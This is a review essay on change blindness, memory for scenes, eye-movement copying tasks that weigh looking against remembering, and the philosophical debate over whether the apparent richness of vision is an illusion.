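Reviewing change blindness experiments in 1997, Simons and Levin took them to suggest that relatively little visual information survives from one view to the next. Others went on to claim that visual representations are sparse or even absent. Simons and Rensink (2005), in *Change blindness*, objected that the experiments could not support such claims unless researchers first ruled out four other possibilities.

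### Four gaps in the inference

A viewer's record of a scene may be gone by the time the viewer needs it. Simons and Rensink cite experiments indicating that detailed representations form but last only about half a second or until a new stimulus replaces them. For example, when one object in an array is replaced by another, people tested afterwards can pick out the new object but not the old one. They can pick out the old one if nothing replaces it and the rest of the array stays in place. So they had some record of the old object, and new input probably displaced it.

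The record may also lie in a pathway that the comparison cannot reach. The brain processes vision for action and vision for recognition in partly separate pathways. If a target shifts while someone is reaching for it, she can make a large correction to her reach without perceiving the shift. Her motor system has information about the target's position that she cannot use to report a change.

A third possibility is that the record is in a format people cannot use to find a change. People quickly pick up the average expression of a crowd of faces, and Haberman and Whitney (2011), in *Efficient summary statistical representation when change localization fails*, report that this kind of information is available even when people cannot locate a change. A viewer might use the average to tell that the crowd looks happier than before, but not whose face changed. An average is not a detailed record,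 but a detailed record could have the same limitation.

Finally, the viewer may have a record that would reveal the change but never compare it with what is in front of her. On a university campus, an experimenter carrying a red-and-white striped basketball asked pedestrians the way to the gymnasium. While they were explaining, a group of people walked past and took the ball. Most of the pedestrians did not report noticing this. But when asked directly what the experimenter had been carrying, most remembered the basketball and could describe its unusual colours.

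Simons and Rensink concluded that no study had ruled out all four possibilities. Missed changes can therefore show limits on the representations people use to see change, but not on those they use to see things that stay the same.

Simons and Rensink also warned against the opposite mistake of treating good memory for a scene as proof that people experience it in detail from moment to moment. In one experiment they describe, a building slowly fades out of a photograph over 12 seconds. Many viewers notice nothing, but when they see the original photograph again, they realise that the building had gone. They didn't see it disappear, but worked out that the two pictures differ, probably with the help of long-term memory. A test that lets people use long-term memory may therefore make their momentary visual representations look more detailed than they are.

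### Coherence theory

According to Rensink's coherence theory, the brain keeps something from each glance, but less than a full picture. In *Seeing, sensing, and scrutinizing* (2000), he uses the theory to explain how attention could protect an object from being overwritten, as the 1997 flicker paper had proposed.

When someone glances at a desk with a mug and a lamp on it, her visual system produces rough descriptions of small patches all over the scene within a few hundred milliseconds. One might describe a group of edges that belong together, and another the slant of a surface. Rensink calls these descriptions proto-objects. They can be quite complex, but the visual system constantly makes new ones, and whatever falls next on the same part of the retina replaces them.

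She then attends to the mug. Rensink compares attention to a hand that grasps a few proto-objects. Feedback between these proto-objects and a collection point he calls the nexus binds them into one object that can survive a brief interruption. If the mug turns from white to blue while she blinks, she sees one mug change colour, because the new input alters the object her attention is holding instead of replacing it.

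When her attention moves to the lamp, the mug dissolves into proto-objects again. Rensink thinks people have little or no visual working memory for anything they aren't attending to. This would explain why changes are hard to find in the flicker experiments. By common estimates, attention can cover about 30 items a second. If each object stayed in memory after a viewer attended to it, she would store the whole picture within a few seconds and find changes easily.

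On Rensink's account, the brain does keep the scene's gist, such as whether it is a harbour or a picnic, and its layout, meaning where the objects are and perhaps a few of their properties. Neither seems to need focused attention. Together they are enough to direct the viewer's eyes and attention to whatever she wants to know about. Because she can form a detailed representation of any object when she needs it, the rest of her brain can work as if every object were represented in detail all the time.

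Rensink calls this arrangement a virtual representation, a term from computer design. He traces the idea to John Stroud, who wrote in 1955 that "the physical object can serve as its own short-term memory". O'Regan's idea of an outside memory was therefore not entirely new, but coherence theory gives a more definite account of what must be inside the head for it to work.

Rensink had also considered whether viewers store plenty of detail and merely fail to compare it. He gave three reasons for doubting this:

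- If the brain could combine two successive pictures, a changing object would produce a distinctive pattern and be easy to find, but people find it hard to search for changes.
- People need only about 20 milliseconds per item to compare things they are already attending to, so the comparison itself does not seem to be what slows them down.
- People cannot add together the detailed contents of successive fixations.

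*Accurate Visual Memory for Previously Attended Objects in Natural Scenes* (Hollingworth and Henderson, 2002) reviews strong evidence that people cannot add fixations together. People who see one pattern of dots before a saccade and another in the same place after it cannot merge the two. In another experiment, grey bars covered half of a picture, and the covered and uncovered halves swapped during a saccade. Every pixel changed, but viewers noticed less than 3 per cent of the time. It is hard to see how they could have missed this if the brain were assembling a picture from successive fixations.

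But these results are evidence only against the brain storing something like a photograph. It might still keep a more abstract record of, for instance, the mug's shape and which way its handle points. Hollingworth and Henderson accept that no composite picture exists, and they tested whether visual memory for an object disappears when attention moves on.

### Memory for objects already seen

In the first experiment, twelve students looked at computer-generated pictures of ordinary places, such as offices and patios, for 20 seconds each, knowing that a memory test would follow. Each picture contained one target object, for example a notepad. An eye tracker followed the students' gaze. In the main condition, the computer waited until the student had looked at the notepad and moved on. Then, during a saccade to another part of the scene, it replaced the notepad with either a different kind of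 object or a different notepad.

Attention reaches the target of a saccade before the eyes do, so the students' attention had already left the notepad when it changed. Under coherence theory, they should not have noticed one notepad replacing another, because the swap didn't change the gist or layout of the scene.

Participants noticed when an object was replaced, whether by another of the same kind or by a different kind of object. In a second experiment, participants also noticed when an object was rotated. On later memory tests, they could tell the object they had seen from another of the same kind and remember which way it had been facing. Hollingworth and Henderson conclude that people keep relatively detailed visual information about objects they have attended to.

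An earlier study shows more clearly how often this memory helps. In *To see and remember* (2001), Hollingworth, Williams and Henderson changed an object in a line drawing during the saccade that took the viewer's eyes away from it. Viewers detected 27 per cent of these changes and falsely reported a change on 2 per cent of trials without one. That detection rate is far higher than coherence theory would allow, but viewers still missed almost three-quarters of the changes.

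Many viewers noticed the change only when they looked back at the object. Even when they did not report a change, they looked at a changed object about 250 milliseconds longer on average than at an unchanged one. These longer looks came after an average of 13.5 fixations elsewhere, so some record of the object had lasted through many shifts of attention. This is also evidence against a theory that allows for more memory, in which visual working memory holds the last three or four objects and drops the oldest as new ones arrive.

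These late reactions show that viewers had stored something, but by Simons and Rensink's standard they do not show that viewers saw the change happen. A person who returns to the notepad and thinks it looks wrong may be comparing it with long-term memory, much like the people who realised the building had gone.

Long-term memory for pictures is good. In a 1970 study, people looked at 2,560 pictures and could then tell them from new ones with about 90 per cent accuracy. After half an hour, they could also tell a picture from its mirror image 86 per cent of the time. Hollingworth and Henderson point out that people might do this by remembering the layout without any details of the objects. Studies of individual objects are more informative. Võ and Wolfe (2012) cite evidence that people can remember objects they have looked at in a scene for hours or even days.

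However, a viewer can remember only what she has taken in, and much of a scene may never reach memory in any detail. Hollingworth and Henderson went back to an earlier experiment in which objects vanished or turned through 90 degrees. Viewers noticed 39.7 per cent of the changes to objects they had already looked at directly, but only 14.2 per cent of those to objects they had not yet looked at. *Demystifying visual awareness*, a 2020 paper, discusses the related suggestion that change blindness partly reflects the poor quality of peripheral vision. If so, some missed changes do mean that the viewer stored no useful detail, because she never took any in.

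Familiarity with a scene also seems to help people notice changes. *We're Not So Blind to Detail After All* (Nautilus magazine, 2023) describes an experiment by the psychologist Michael Cohen and his colleagues. Participants stared at the centre of flickering pictures and tried to notice when the periphery was scrambled or in black and white. They did better with scenes they had already become familiar with. They were also readier to report alterations in these scenes, but that cannot fully explain the improvement, because they were also better at telling altered pictures from unaltered ones.

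Stored knowledge of a scene can therefore affect what people notice in it. But the experiment is weak evidence of memory for detail, because scrambling the whole periphery is a very coarse change that a viewer might detect from her memory of the gist and layout. Familiarity also does not always help people find changes. The Psychonomic Society's *When your own mother might be an invisible gorilla* describes experiments in which participants did not spontaneously use their familiarity with an object to find a change, even when the familiar object was always the one that changed.

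### Remembering both versions

An experimenter has to show that a viewer remembered both the old object and the new one on the same trial to establish that the viewer could have compared them. Otherwise, the viewer might have remembered only the old object on some trials and only the new one on others.

In one experiment of this kind, people saw four, six or eight line drawings for a second, then a blank for 350 milliseconds, and then the drawings again, usually with one replaced. They had to choose between the old object and a drawing that had not appeared, and do the same for the new object. They also said whether they had noticed a change. The instructions encouraged them to say yes if they had any idea where the change was, so that a "no" would mean they had missed it.

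A viewer who remembered neither object would get both choices right a quarter of the time by guessing. If she always remembered exactly one, she would get both right half the time. The experimenters allowed for guessing in both cases and concluded that people sometimes had information about both objects even on trials where they missed the change. They seem to have missed it on those trials because they did not compare what they remembered about the two objects.

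This does not explain every missed change. In an experiment similar to the door experiment, missing the change seems to have gone along with failing to remember. Participants dealt with an experimenter, whom another secretly replaced, and then tried to pick both out of a line-up. Levin, Seiffert and colleagues (2018) report in *Are failures to look, to represent, or to learn associated with change* that people who missed the swap often did no better than chance with either face, while people who noticed it did considerably better.

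Levin and colleagues also describe an experiment with the opposite result. People watched a short video in which an actor or a piece of clothing changed. Those who missed the change recognised the altered features just as well as those who noticed it. The results may differ because people watching a video have more attention to spare than people in a conversation, but that is only a guess.

Levin and colleagues began their own experiments with a task that gave people good reason to pay attention. Eighty students watched four instructional videos about online forms and spreadsheets. In each video, icons or coloured areas changed while the screen went blank for a tenth of a second, and a beep marked the moment. The students knew to expect changes and detected 57 per cent of them. They then chose which of two versions had been on the screen before the change, and which of two had been there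 after it. They were right 92 per cent of the time when they had noticed the change and 75 per cent when they had missed it.

Guessing would give 50 per cent correct. If we assume that a student either knew the answer or guessed, a score of 75 per cent means she knew it half the time, and a score of 92 per cent means she knew it 84 per cent of the time. So students who missed a change often remembered what they had seen, but less often than students who noticed it. For 60 per cent of the missed changes, students had looked at the relevant area for at least a sixth of a second both before and after the change, much the same as for the changes they detected, so these misses were not simply failures to look.

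People therefore probably miss changes for several reasons. Sometimes they have too little information about one of the objects, and sometimes they have enough about both but don't use it. We can't tell from these percentages how often each happens outside the experiments, because that seems to depend heavily on what people are doing.

### Gradual changes

People also miss changes in plain view if they happen slowly enough. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, asked what people remember in these cases. Participants watched a 20-second online video in which a large area, such as a floor or a boat, gradually changed colour over 16 seconds, for instance from yellow to orange. A few quick changes elsewhere showed that the scene was not static. In one experiment, only 14 of 417 participants mentioned the slow change or gave an answer that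 might have referred to it.

When the video ended, a cover hid the area and a recorded word told participants which part of the scene to think about. Some participants saw a plain grey cover, which leaves short-lived visual traces mostly undisturbed, while others saw a busy cartoon, which disrupts those traces. Participants then saw the scene again and judged whether the area was the same colour as just before the cover appeared.

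After the grey cover, participants said "same" more often to the final colour than to the initial one, so they seemed to remember the recent past fairly precisely. After the cartoon, they said "same" about equally often to both. They were much less likely to accept a very different colour, such as blue after a change from yellow to orange, so they were not merely guessing. They also accepted a colour halfway between the initial and final ones. This suggests they had one vague memory covering the whole range rather than separate memories of the beginning and the end.

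In another experiment, the area stayed the same colour throughout. After the cartoon, participants were about as likely to accept a similar colour that had never appeared as the colour they had been looking at for 20 seconds. After the grey cover, they accepted the similar colour much less often. The longer-lasting memory seems to be very coarse, at least for colour.

Even a perfect comparison of everything a participant had stored would have given her no reason to think that anything had changed. Her precise trace would contain the latest orange, because new input had already overwritten the yellow. Her coarse memory would fit yellow, orange and the shades in between, so it would not conflict with the precise trace. Slow changes differ in this way from the sudden changes that people could have noticed by comparing what they remembered.

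Earlier work with rotating scenes also suggests that the brain keeps updating its record of a scene without the viewer noticing. People don't notice when the viewpoint turns gradually, but they do notice when it returns to where it started. By then, their record of the scene seems to have changed with the view.

Some doubt remains about the separation between the two kinds of memory. In the first experiment, the difference between initial and final colours depended significantly on the type of cover. The second, larger experiment produced similar-looking results, but the dependence was not significant. Frey and colleagues suggest testing a slow change between colours that even a coarse memory can tell apart, such as yellow and blue. If coarse memories are the problem, people should notice this change. If they still miss it, a failure to compare would be the better explanation.

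### What claim (b) can still say

O'Regan and Noë claimed (b) that the brain builds no detailed internal model of the scene. There is good support for one form of this claim, that the brain does not seem to join successive fixations into a lasting picture. The experiments with dots and grey bars are more direct evidence for this than change blindness is. Hollingworth and Henderson agree on this point, even though they defend visual memory.

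The claim is much less plausible if it means that people keep no visual information about things they are no longer attending to. In Rensink's account, people keep at least the gist and layout of a scene, and their memory for particular notepads includes more than that. O'Regan and Noë could accept much of this, since they allowed for some storage that is unavailable to awareness. But people can deliberately use some of these memories, for instance to choose the right notepad in a test, so not all of the storage is unavailable to awareness.

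Whether gist, layout and a growing set of remembered objects count as a detailed internal model depends partly on how much detail one demands. Someone who looks around an office for 20 seconds may end up with a visual record of many of the things in it. But a scene seems detailed almost at once, so a supporter of (b) can still say that a record built up this slowly does not explain the impression of detail.

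Nor can missed changes exclude a detailed representation that forms at each fixation and fades within half a second.

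## When do people look again instead of remembering?

Even when people could remember something from one glance to the next, they may not bother if they can simply look again. This is claim (a), the weakest of the three claims about outside memory. Researchers usually test it with a copying task that Dana Ballard, Mary Hayhoe and their colleagues at the University of Rochester developed in the early 1990s.

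### Copying a pattern of blocks

*Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task* (Pelz, 1995), a thesis that Hayhoe and Ballard supervised, describes a version with real blocks. Ten people each sat in front of a nearly upright board with three areas. The model area held a pattern of eight blocks in four colours, and the resource area held twelve loose blocks. Participants used the loose blocks to build a copy of the pattern in the third area, the workspace. They had to work as fast as they could without making errors and use only one hand, so they moved one block at a time. Otherwise they could do the task however they liked.

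In a typical move, a participant looked at the model, picked up a block of the right colour, looked at the model again, and put the block in its place. She presumably used the first look to find out which colour she needed and the second to find out where the block went. Sometimes she looked at the model only once, before or after picking up the block, and sometimes not at all, relying on what she remembered from earlier moves. About 90 per cent of moves followed one of these four patterns.

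The second look is surprising because people only have to remember one block's colour and position. Pelz points out that they can easily memorise several blocks of such a pattern at once. He concludes that using working memory takes more effort than moving the eyes, and that people balance the two.

Hayhoe, Bensinger and Ballard (1998), in *Task Constraints in Visual Working-Memory*, investigated what people retain between looks. Participants used a mouse to drag blocks on a computer screen and copy a model pattern, while the researchers changed the colours of blocks during saccades. Participants rarely reported the changes, but they sometimes looked at the model for longer afterwards, depending on when in the task the change happened. Some information about the old colour must have survived the saccade, as it did in Hollingworth's experiments, where people looked longer at changed objects.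 So people who look back at a block may already have stored something about it.

### What a look costs

Pelz's explanation implies that people should remember more when looking becomes more expensive. A simple formula shows how this could work. Suppose someone has N items to copy and takes in n of them at each look. She needs N/n looks, and if each one costs L, they cost (N/n)L in total. Let s be the cost of holding one item in memory for as long as it takes to place one. If she holds all n items until she has placed the whole group, each item costs sn, and all N items cost Nsn. The total cost is therefore

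(N/n)L + Nsn.

Taking in more items at each look makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at n = √(L/s).

As an illustration with invented numbers, let N = 6 and s = 1:

| Items per look (n) | Total cost if a look costs 1 | Total cost if a look costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 24 + 6 = 30 |
| 2 | 3 + 12 = 15 | 12 + 12 = 24 |
| 3 | 2 + 18 = 20 | 8 + 18 = 26 |

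The best number of items to take in per look grows with the square root of the effort a look requires, so looking must take four times as much effort before it is best to remember twice as much. For example, it is best to take in one item when a look requires 1 unit of effort and two when it requires 4. The total number of items to copy doesn't affect the best number per look.

Nobody has measured L and s for a real person, so the formula cannot predict exactly how many items someone will remember. It does predict that people will remember more per look when looking gets harder and less when remembering gets harder.

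### Turning round

In *When Natural Behavior Engages Working Memory*, Draschkow, Kallmayer and Nobre (2021) made looking harder by increasing how far people had to turn. They asked 24 people in a virtual room to copy model arrangements of eight objects as quickly as possible. The objects were cubes with pictures of unfamiliar things that are difficult to name. The model was either in the same direction as the workspace or 45, 90 or 135 degrees away from it.

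To place an object correctly, a participant needed two pieces of information: what it was and where it went. If she picked up an object and then looked at the model before placing it, the researchers counted one piece as remembered. If she placed it without looking back, they counted two, and if she placed two objects in a row without looking back, they counted four.

In the easiest condition, participants used only one piece of information between looks 60 per cent of the time. When they had to turn 135 degrees to see the model, this fell to less than 30 per cent, and they used two pieces nearly half the time. The average rose from about one piece to about two. The formula predicts an increase, but the amounts are small. Even at 135 degrees, participants typically remembered one object at a time, although estimates of working memory capacity are around four.

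Participants might have done better to remember more. Within each condition, they finished an arrangement faster when they used more information per look, though the benefit levelled off beyond two or three pieces. If only speed mattered, they were looking back too often. Perhaps remembering also takes effort that people prefer to avoid. But Draschkow and colleagues did not control how much anyone remembered, and participants may have both remembered more and worked faster when they were more alert or the arrangement was easier.

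### Waiting

People may also have to wait before they can look again. In the second experiment of *Just-in-Time Encoding Into Visual Working Memory Is Contingent Upon Constant Availability* (Hoogerbrugge, Strauch and colleagues, 2024), 15 people copied a model made up of six abstract shapes from one side of a screen to the other. In one condition, the model appeared as soon as they looked towards it. In the others, they first had to look at an hourglass for two seconds on average, and could then study the model for as long as they liked.

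Participants correctly placed a median of 1.35 shapes per look without the wait and between 2.41 and 2.68 with it. With the wait, they also made more errors, roughly one per trial instead of one every three trials, and took about five seconds longer per trial, excluding time spent looking at the hourglass.

The researchers had expected people to remember even more when they could not predict the wait. In one condition the wait was always two seconds, while in another it varied between zero and four. This made no significant difference. The formula gives a possible reason. If a participant has to decide how much to memorise before she knows how long the next wait will be, her decision should depend on the average wait, which was the same in both conditions. With only 15 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

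The first experiment, with 23 other participants, fits the formula less well. The model appeared and disappeared on a schedule that participants could not control. When it was always visible, they correctly placed a median of 0.80 shapes per look. When it was visible for only about two seconds in every six, they placed only slightly more, 0.97. They made more fixations on the model each time they looked, 2.69 instead of 1.83, so they were probably trying to memorise more of it. The formula leaves out the time it takes to memorise something, and Hoogerbrugge and colleagues suggest that participants did not have long enough to memorise more because the shapes were complicated.

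### People with poor memory

The formula also predicts that people who find it harder to remember things will look more often. *Eye Movements as Proxy for Visual Working Memory Usage* (Böing, Ten Brink and colleagues, 2023) compared 24 people with Korsakoff syndrome and 27 healthy controls. Korsakoff syndrome results from a severe lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking, and makes it very hard to form new memories. Both groups copied six shapes, first with the model always visible and then with a two-second wait before it appeared.

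When the model was always visible, patients looked at it a median of 2.14 times for each shape they placed correctly, and controls 1.59 times. When they had to wait to see it, the medians fell to 1.20 for patients and 0.77 for controls, so controls were placing more than one shape per look. As the formula predicts, both groups looked less when looking took longer, and patients looked more than controls in both conditions.

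Böing and colleagues' results do not clearly support their claim that patients looked disproportionately often when they had to wait to look. The wait's effect on the number of looks per correct shape did not differ significantly between patients and controls. The wait did hurt patients' performance much more. With it, patients typically placed only 3.54 of the six shapes correctly before the 42-second limit, while controls placed 5.85.

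Poor memory may not be the only reason patients looked more. Korsakoff syndrome also affects planning and the ability to switch strategies, and some patients may not have understood how to make the model appear. Patients often looked towards the hourglass but looked away before the two seconds were up. Patients with lower scores on memory tests did not reliably look more often, once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they made. Böing and colleagues suggest that patients may be reluctant to use their memory because it takes so much effort, even when they could remember another shape or two. They also suggest that people may look back to reassure themselves.

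### Memory capacity and habit

In *Regulating Memory Use*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether healthy people with a larger working memory take in more at each look. They ran two experiments, each with 60 people in the final sample. Participants copied a model made of six tilted bars on a computer. They could see the model only while the cursor was in the model area, so they could not look at it while they worked. To make looking take more effort, the researchers moved the model from five grid squares away to eight.

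The researchers measured capacity with a separate test. Six bars appeared for a fifth of a second, and after a short gap participants saw them again and said whether one had changed. The capacity estimate is K = N × (H − F), where N is the number of bars, H is the proportion of changes the person detects, and F is the proportion of unchanged displays on which she wrongly reports a change. Someone who detects 70 per cent of changes and wrongly reports a change on 20 per cent of unchanged displays has a K of 6 × (0.7 − 0.2), or three bars.

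Moving the model further away raised the average number of bars per look from 1.41 to 1.58. But the correlation between people's capacity and the number of bars they took in per look was almost exactly zero, whether the model was near or far.

In the second experiment, participants had only 30 seconds for each pattern. The average number of bars they took in per look again rose with distance, from 1.30 to 1.60. This time, people with a higher capacity took in fewer, with correlations of −0.31 when the model was near and −0.50 when it was far. They were also more consistent, and more often copied exactly one bar at a time. Zheng and colleagues think that a higher capacity may help people stick to one way of doing the task under pressure, though they did not measure this directly.

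Kumle, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour*, found a weak relationship in the opposite direction. They combined three studies that used the virtual-reality task, with 220 participants in total. In the study that measured capacity (100 participants), people with a higher capacity used slightly more information per look. Capacity and the ability to resist distraction together explained only about 8 per cent of the differences between people. The disagreement with Zheng and colleagues may come from the capacity tests. Kumle and colleagues had people remember things while solving other problems, such as simple sums, which may be closer to what copying requires. The time limits also differed.

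How much people choose to remember seems to be a fairly stable habit. Participants who used more information than others when the model was close generally also did so when it was 90 degrees away (a rank correlation of 0.73). When thirty people did the task twice, about a week apart, their ranking stayed mostly the same.

The same data allow a stricter check on the formula. Suppose that having to turn to the model increases the effort of a look by the same factor for everyone. Then √(L/s) should rise by an equal proportion for everyone, however much effort remembering takes them. People who already remember more should show a larger absolute increase but the same proportional increase. Kumle and colleagues found that heavier users of memory did increase their use by more, and that the proportional increase was not significantly related to their starting level. Other formulas would predict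 this too, so it is only modest support.

The formula predicts the effect of working memory capacity less well. If a larger capacity made each item easier to hold, people with more of it should take in clearly more per look, but they do not. Either capacity has little effect on the effort of remembering, or habits and worries about making mistakes matter more than they do in the formula.

### What looking again leaves open

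These experiments support claim (a) well. People often look again when looking is easy and store more when it is harder. Outside memory is therefore one option, and the same person will use it more or less as circumstances change.

This flexibility weakens any argument from (a) to (b), the claim that the brain builds no detailed internal model. Hoogerbrugge's participants placed between one and two shapes per look when the model they were copying appeared immediately, but participants in the same experiment could place more than two when they had to wait for it, so the lower number was not the limit of what they could store. Similarly, even if the brain usually relies on looking again for details, it might be able to build a more detailed internal model if there were enough reason to.

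However, the copying experiments don't suggest that people can store a whole scene in detail. When looking back became harder, people remembered about one more object, which is well within the usual estimates of working memory. But the experiments aren't designed to detect a detailed memory, because they measure what people use between looks, and people may hold more than they use. Kumle and colleagues cite earlier work in which people looked back at the model while they still had usable information in memory. The experiments would also miss a detailed record that faded in half a second, or one that a person could not use to choose and place a block.

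The copying task provides even less evidence about (c), the claim that visual experience consists in skilled exploration. O'Regan and Noë would expect a participant to look up from the block in her hand to the coloured pattern to see where the block goes, and so would someone who thinks that internal representations produce her experience. Both sides can also accept that she looks up less often if it takes more effort. Böing's patients looked back more often than the controls, but this does not show whether the puzzle seemed any less complete to them.

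## Is the apparent richness of vision an illusion?

A website shows six playing cards, perhaps all kings, queens and jacks, and asks the visitor to choose one silently and remember it. The cards disappear, and after a brief distraction five cards appear. Her card is missing, as if the computer had read her mind. In *Is Seeing All It Seems?*, the philosopher Andy Clark (2002) admits he went through the trick three times without working it out. All five cards are new, but they are the same general kind as the first six. Apart from his own card, he had remembered little about the first six except that many were royal.

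The visitor would probably say that she had seen all six cards clearly. According to the grand illusion hypothesis, people who say such things are wrong about how much detail their visual experience contains. The hypothesis is one way out of a conflict between three claims, each of which has some appeal:

1. Visual experience is as detailed as it seems.
2. A person can experience detail only if her brain contains an equally detailed representation of it.
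3. The brain contains no such representation.

Suppose the view from a window seems detailed all over. The first two claims then imply that the viewer's brain represents it in detail all over, which contradicts the third. But someone who thinks the view seems much sketchier could accept all three claims.

Supporters of the grand illusion hypothesis reject the first claim. Noë, Clark and, in his later work, O'Regan reject the second. One could also reject the third, since the evidence on memory for scenes does not rule out a detailed representation that forms at each fixation and soon fades. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe has suggested that people experience plenty of detail from moment to moment and forget almost all of it immediately.

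Clark finds it hard to believe, in some cases, that people were conscious of what they failed to report and then forgot it, as Wolfe suggests. In a well-known experiment on inattentional blindness, 35 per cent of viewers counting basketball passes in a film failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the players. The gorilla could be on screen for as long as nine seconds, which is a long time to be conscious of something and then lose all memory of it. Wolfe's suggestion is more plausible for the suit of a card glimpsed for a fraction of a second.

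### The illusion view

In 1995, Susan Blackmore and colleagues studied missed changes by moving the whole picture as they altered it, which avoided the expense of eye tracking. In a passage that Noë and colleagues quote, they wrote that we believe we see a "complete, dynamic picture of a stable, uniformly detailed, and colourful world". They thought the brain might have only a brief retinal image, a very sketchy higher-level representation and a mechanism that redirects attention when something changes. They concluded that the richness of our visual world is, to that extent, an illusion.

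O'Regan had also used the word "illusion" in 1992, because a viewer who can look up any detail immediately never notices that she lacked it.

Blackmore and O'Regan meant that people are mistaken about their own visual experience, not that the world is less detailed than it looks. Many philosophers have held that people can be wrong about how things are but not about how things look to them. According to the grand illusion hypothesis, people can also be wrong about how things look to them.

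Clark sees little room for a mistake about how things seem to him, such as whether he seems to see colours right out to the edge of his view. He could still draw a wrong conclusion from how things seem, for instance that his brain keeps a full-colour picture of the scene and constantly updates it. But that would be a smaller, technical error about the brain.

Dennett thinks the mistake is roughly of this theoretical kind but that everyone makes it, calling it "a theorist's illusion" and adding that "we are all theorists". Noë and colleagues take him to mean that ordinary people tacitly assume they can experience detail only if it is in their heads, which is the second of the three claims. Dennett himself says that people tend to assume there is more in the brain than there has to be. He and Noë therefore largely agree about what the brain needs but disagree about what ordinary people believe.

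Blackmore also thinks that people hold a theory of vision in which each glance adds detail to a picture, and this picture is what we see (*There is no stream of consciousness*, 2002). She has her students ask themselves "Am I conscious now?" as often as they can each day. They often report that they always seem to be conscious when they ask, but become less sure about the moment before. Blackmore has done similar practice for many years, and it no longer seems to her that she has a stream of rich visual pictures.

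Blackmore's report can support either side. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. If the impression of richness fades with study and practice, it is more like a belief than like that kind of illusion. But Blackmore says the research changed her experience of seeing as well as her understanding of it. If so, her experience now is poor evidence of what she experienced before, or of what other people experience.

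### Detail in the world

Noë and colleagues argue that the illusion view depends on the reconstructionist idea that seeing is the building of a detailed internal model. If that idea were right, the lack of such a model would show that people do not see the detail they think they see. But Noë and colleagues take change blindness to be evidence against the idea, and nobody can consistently reject it and then rely on it to argue for an illusion. Missed changes suggest at most that the brain lacks certain representations, which does not show that seeing requires them.

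On their alternative view, people see a scene by looking around it. People can't take in a page of newsprint in a single fixation, but they can still read the page. Similarly, poor vision outside the fovea limits what they can learn from one fixation, but not what they can learn by looking around. Clark agrees, and thinks the illusion view assumes that everything in an experience must be present at one instant.

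This helps explain the detail a person picks up over ten seconds of looking around, but it does less to explain why a view seems detailed almost as soon as she looks at it, an impression Beatson and colleagues stressed.

Noë and colleagues also think that their opponents misdescribe experience. They use the window example to argue that nobody takes a scene to be equally sharp all at once. The physicist Ernst Mach had a related difficulty when he tried to draw his own visual field. He let the drawing fade to white at the edges, although things at the edge of sight do not look white.

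Their answer to Dennett is that ordinary perceivers don't theorize about how they see. A woman looking at a garden forms beliefs about the garden, not about her brain. It seems to her, correctly, that the detail is in the garden.

O'Regan, who already doubted the word "illusion" in 1998, came to reject the view that visual consciousness is an illusion. Noë and O'Regan (2000), in *Perception, Attention and the Grand Illusion*, list O'Regan's own 1992 paper among the works that take this view, and conclude that there is no such illusion. In 2001, O'Regan and Noë called the conflict between seeing little and seeming to see everything only an apparent paradox.

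### Presence as access

Noe and O'Regan use the example of a cat behind a picket fence to explain how detail that a viewer does not see clearly can still be present to her. The hidden parts of the cat seem to be there because she knows, in a practical way, that a step to the side would reveal them. Noe and O'Regan call this an "experienced presence", as opposed to the "thought presence" of the hallway outside her door.

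They explain the apparent detail of a whole scene in the same way. The titles on a bookcase at the edge of someone's view are present to her because she knows how to bring them into focus. Her feeling that all the detail is present consists in this practical knowledge, and it does not mislead her, because she can get at the titles. Noë compares perception in general to the way a blind person taps her way around a cluttered space, perceiving it over time and not all at once.

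Clark describes a reading experiment that fits this explanation well. A computer tracks a reader's eyes as she looks at a page of text on a screen. It displays real text only in a window of about 18 characters around the point where she is looking, and fills the rest of the page with junk. Because the window moves with her eyes, she notices nothing odd and reports an ordinary, stable page. Her impression of the page seems to depend heavily on what she finds wherever she looks.

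The experiment does not show whether such impressions are mistaken in normal life. The reader is wrong about this page but would have been right about an ordinary one. Even here, she can correctly see with her peripheral vision that print covers the page. A supporter of the illusion view could reply that the junk would have bothered her if she had been experiencing individual letters all over the page. That reply is quite persuasive, though it assumes she would notice a difference in her experience if there were one.

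O'Regan and Noë compare the visual field to a refrigerator light, an analogy they credit to a 1999 paper by Thomas. The light seems to be on all the time because it is on whenever anyone opens the door to check. Similarly, a viewer can check whether she sees everything in a scene only by attending to each part, and she sees each part as soon as she attends to it. She therefore always has the impression of seeing everything.

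The refrigerator-light analogy fits awkwardly with the claim that there is no illusion. The light is off when the door is closed, and anyone who thinks otherwise is mistaken. O'Regan and Noë's claim therefore holds only if people believe merely that the light will come on when they open the door. The analogy does not show which belief people have about their own vision. It also suggests that introspection is a poor way to settle the matter. If asking "Am I conscious now?" makes a person conscious, as opening the door turns on the light, Blackmore's students would always find themselves conscious, whatever had been going on a moment earlier.

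### What surprise reveals

People's reactions to change blindness may also be evidence of what they believe. Levin, Momen, Drivdahl and Simons (2000) described change blindness experiments to people who knew nothing about them, showed them still pictures with the change pointed out, and asked whether they would have noticed it. According to Cohen, in *The Grand Grand Illusion Illusion*, they predicted success far more often than people actually succeed. Blackmore adds that people overestimate others' ability as well as their own.

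People also overestimate their ability to notice changes after watching videos in which the change happens in real time, which suggests that the overestimate doesn't arise only because pointing out a change makes it look easier to find. Cohen cites work by Scholl and colleagues in which participants admitted that they were bad at noticing changes but still underestimated how bad they were.

Dennett thinks change blindness surprises people because they believed they had the detail in their heads. Noë and colleagues compare the surprise to that of people at a magic show, who thought they would notice what happened in front of them and did not. Noë and O'Regan suggest that it also resembles the surprise of someone who tries to type with a splint on her little finger and discovers how much she used that finger. People are similarly unaware of how much they move their eyes.

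Cohen, a philosopher, sorts the possible illusions by the belief that is supposed to be false. For missed changes to expose a grand illusion, he argues, the belief must really be false, ordinary people must hold it, and the experiments must refute it. He considers three candidates from the literature and then offers his own, in the last row:

| Belief | Is it false? | Do ordinary people hold it? | Do missed changes refute it? |
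|---|---|---|---|
| The world is stable and full of detail | No | Not in dispute | No |
| The brain's visual representations are detailed all over | Probably not | No | No |
| The visual system uses representations | No | No | No |
| People notice large objects and events in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |

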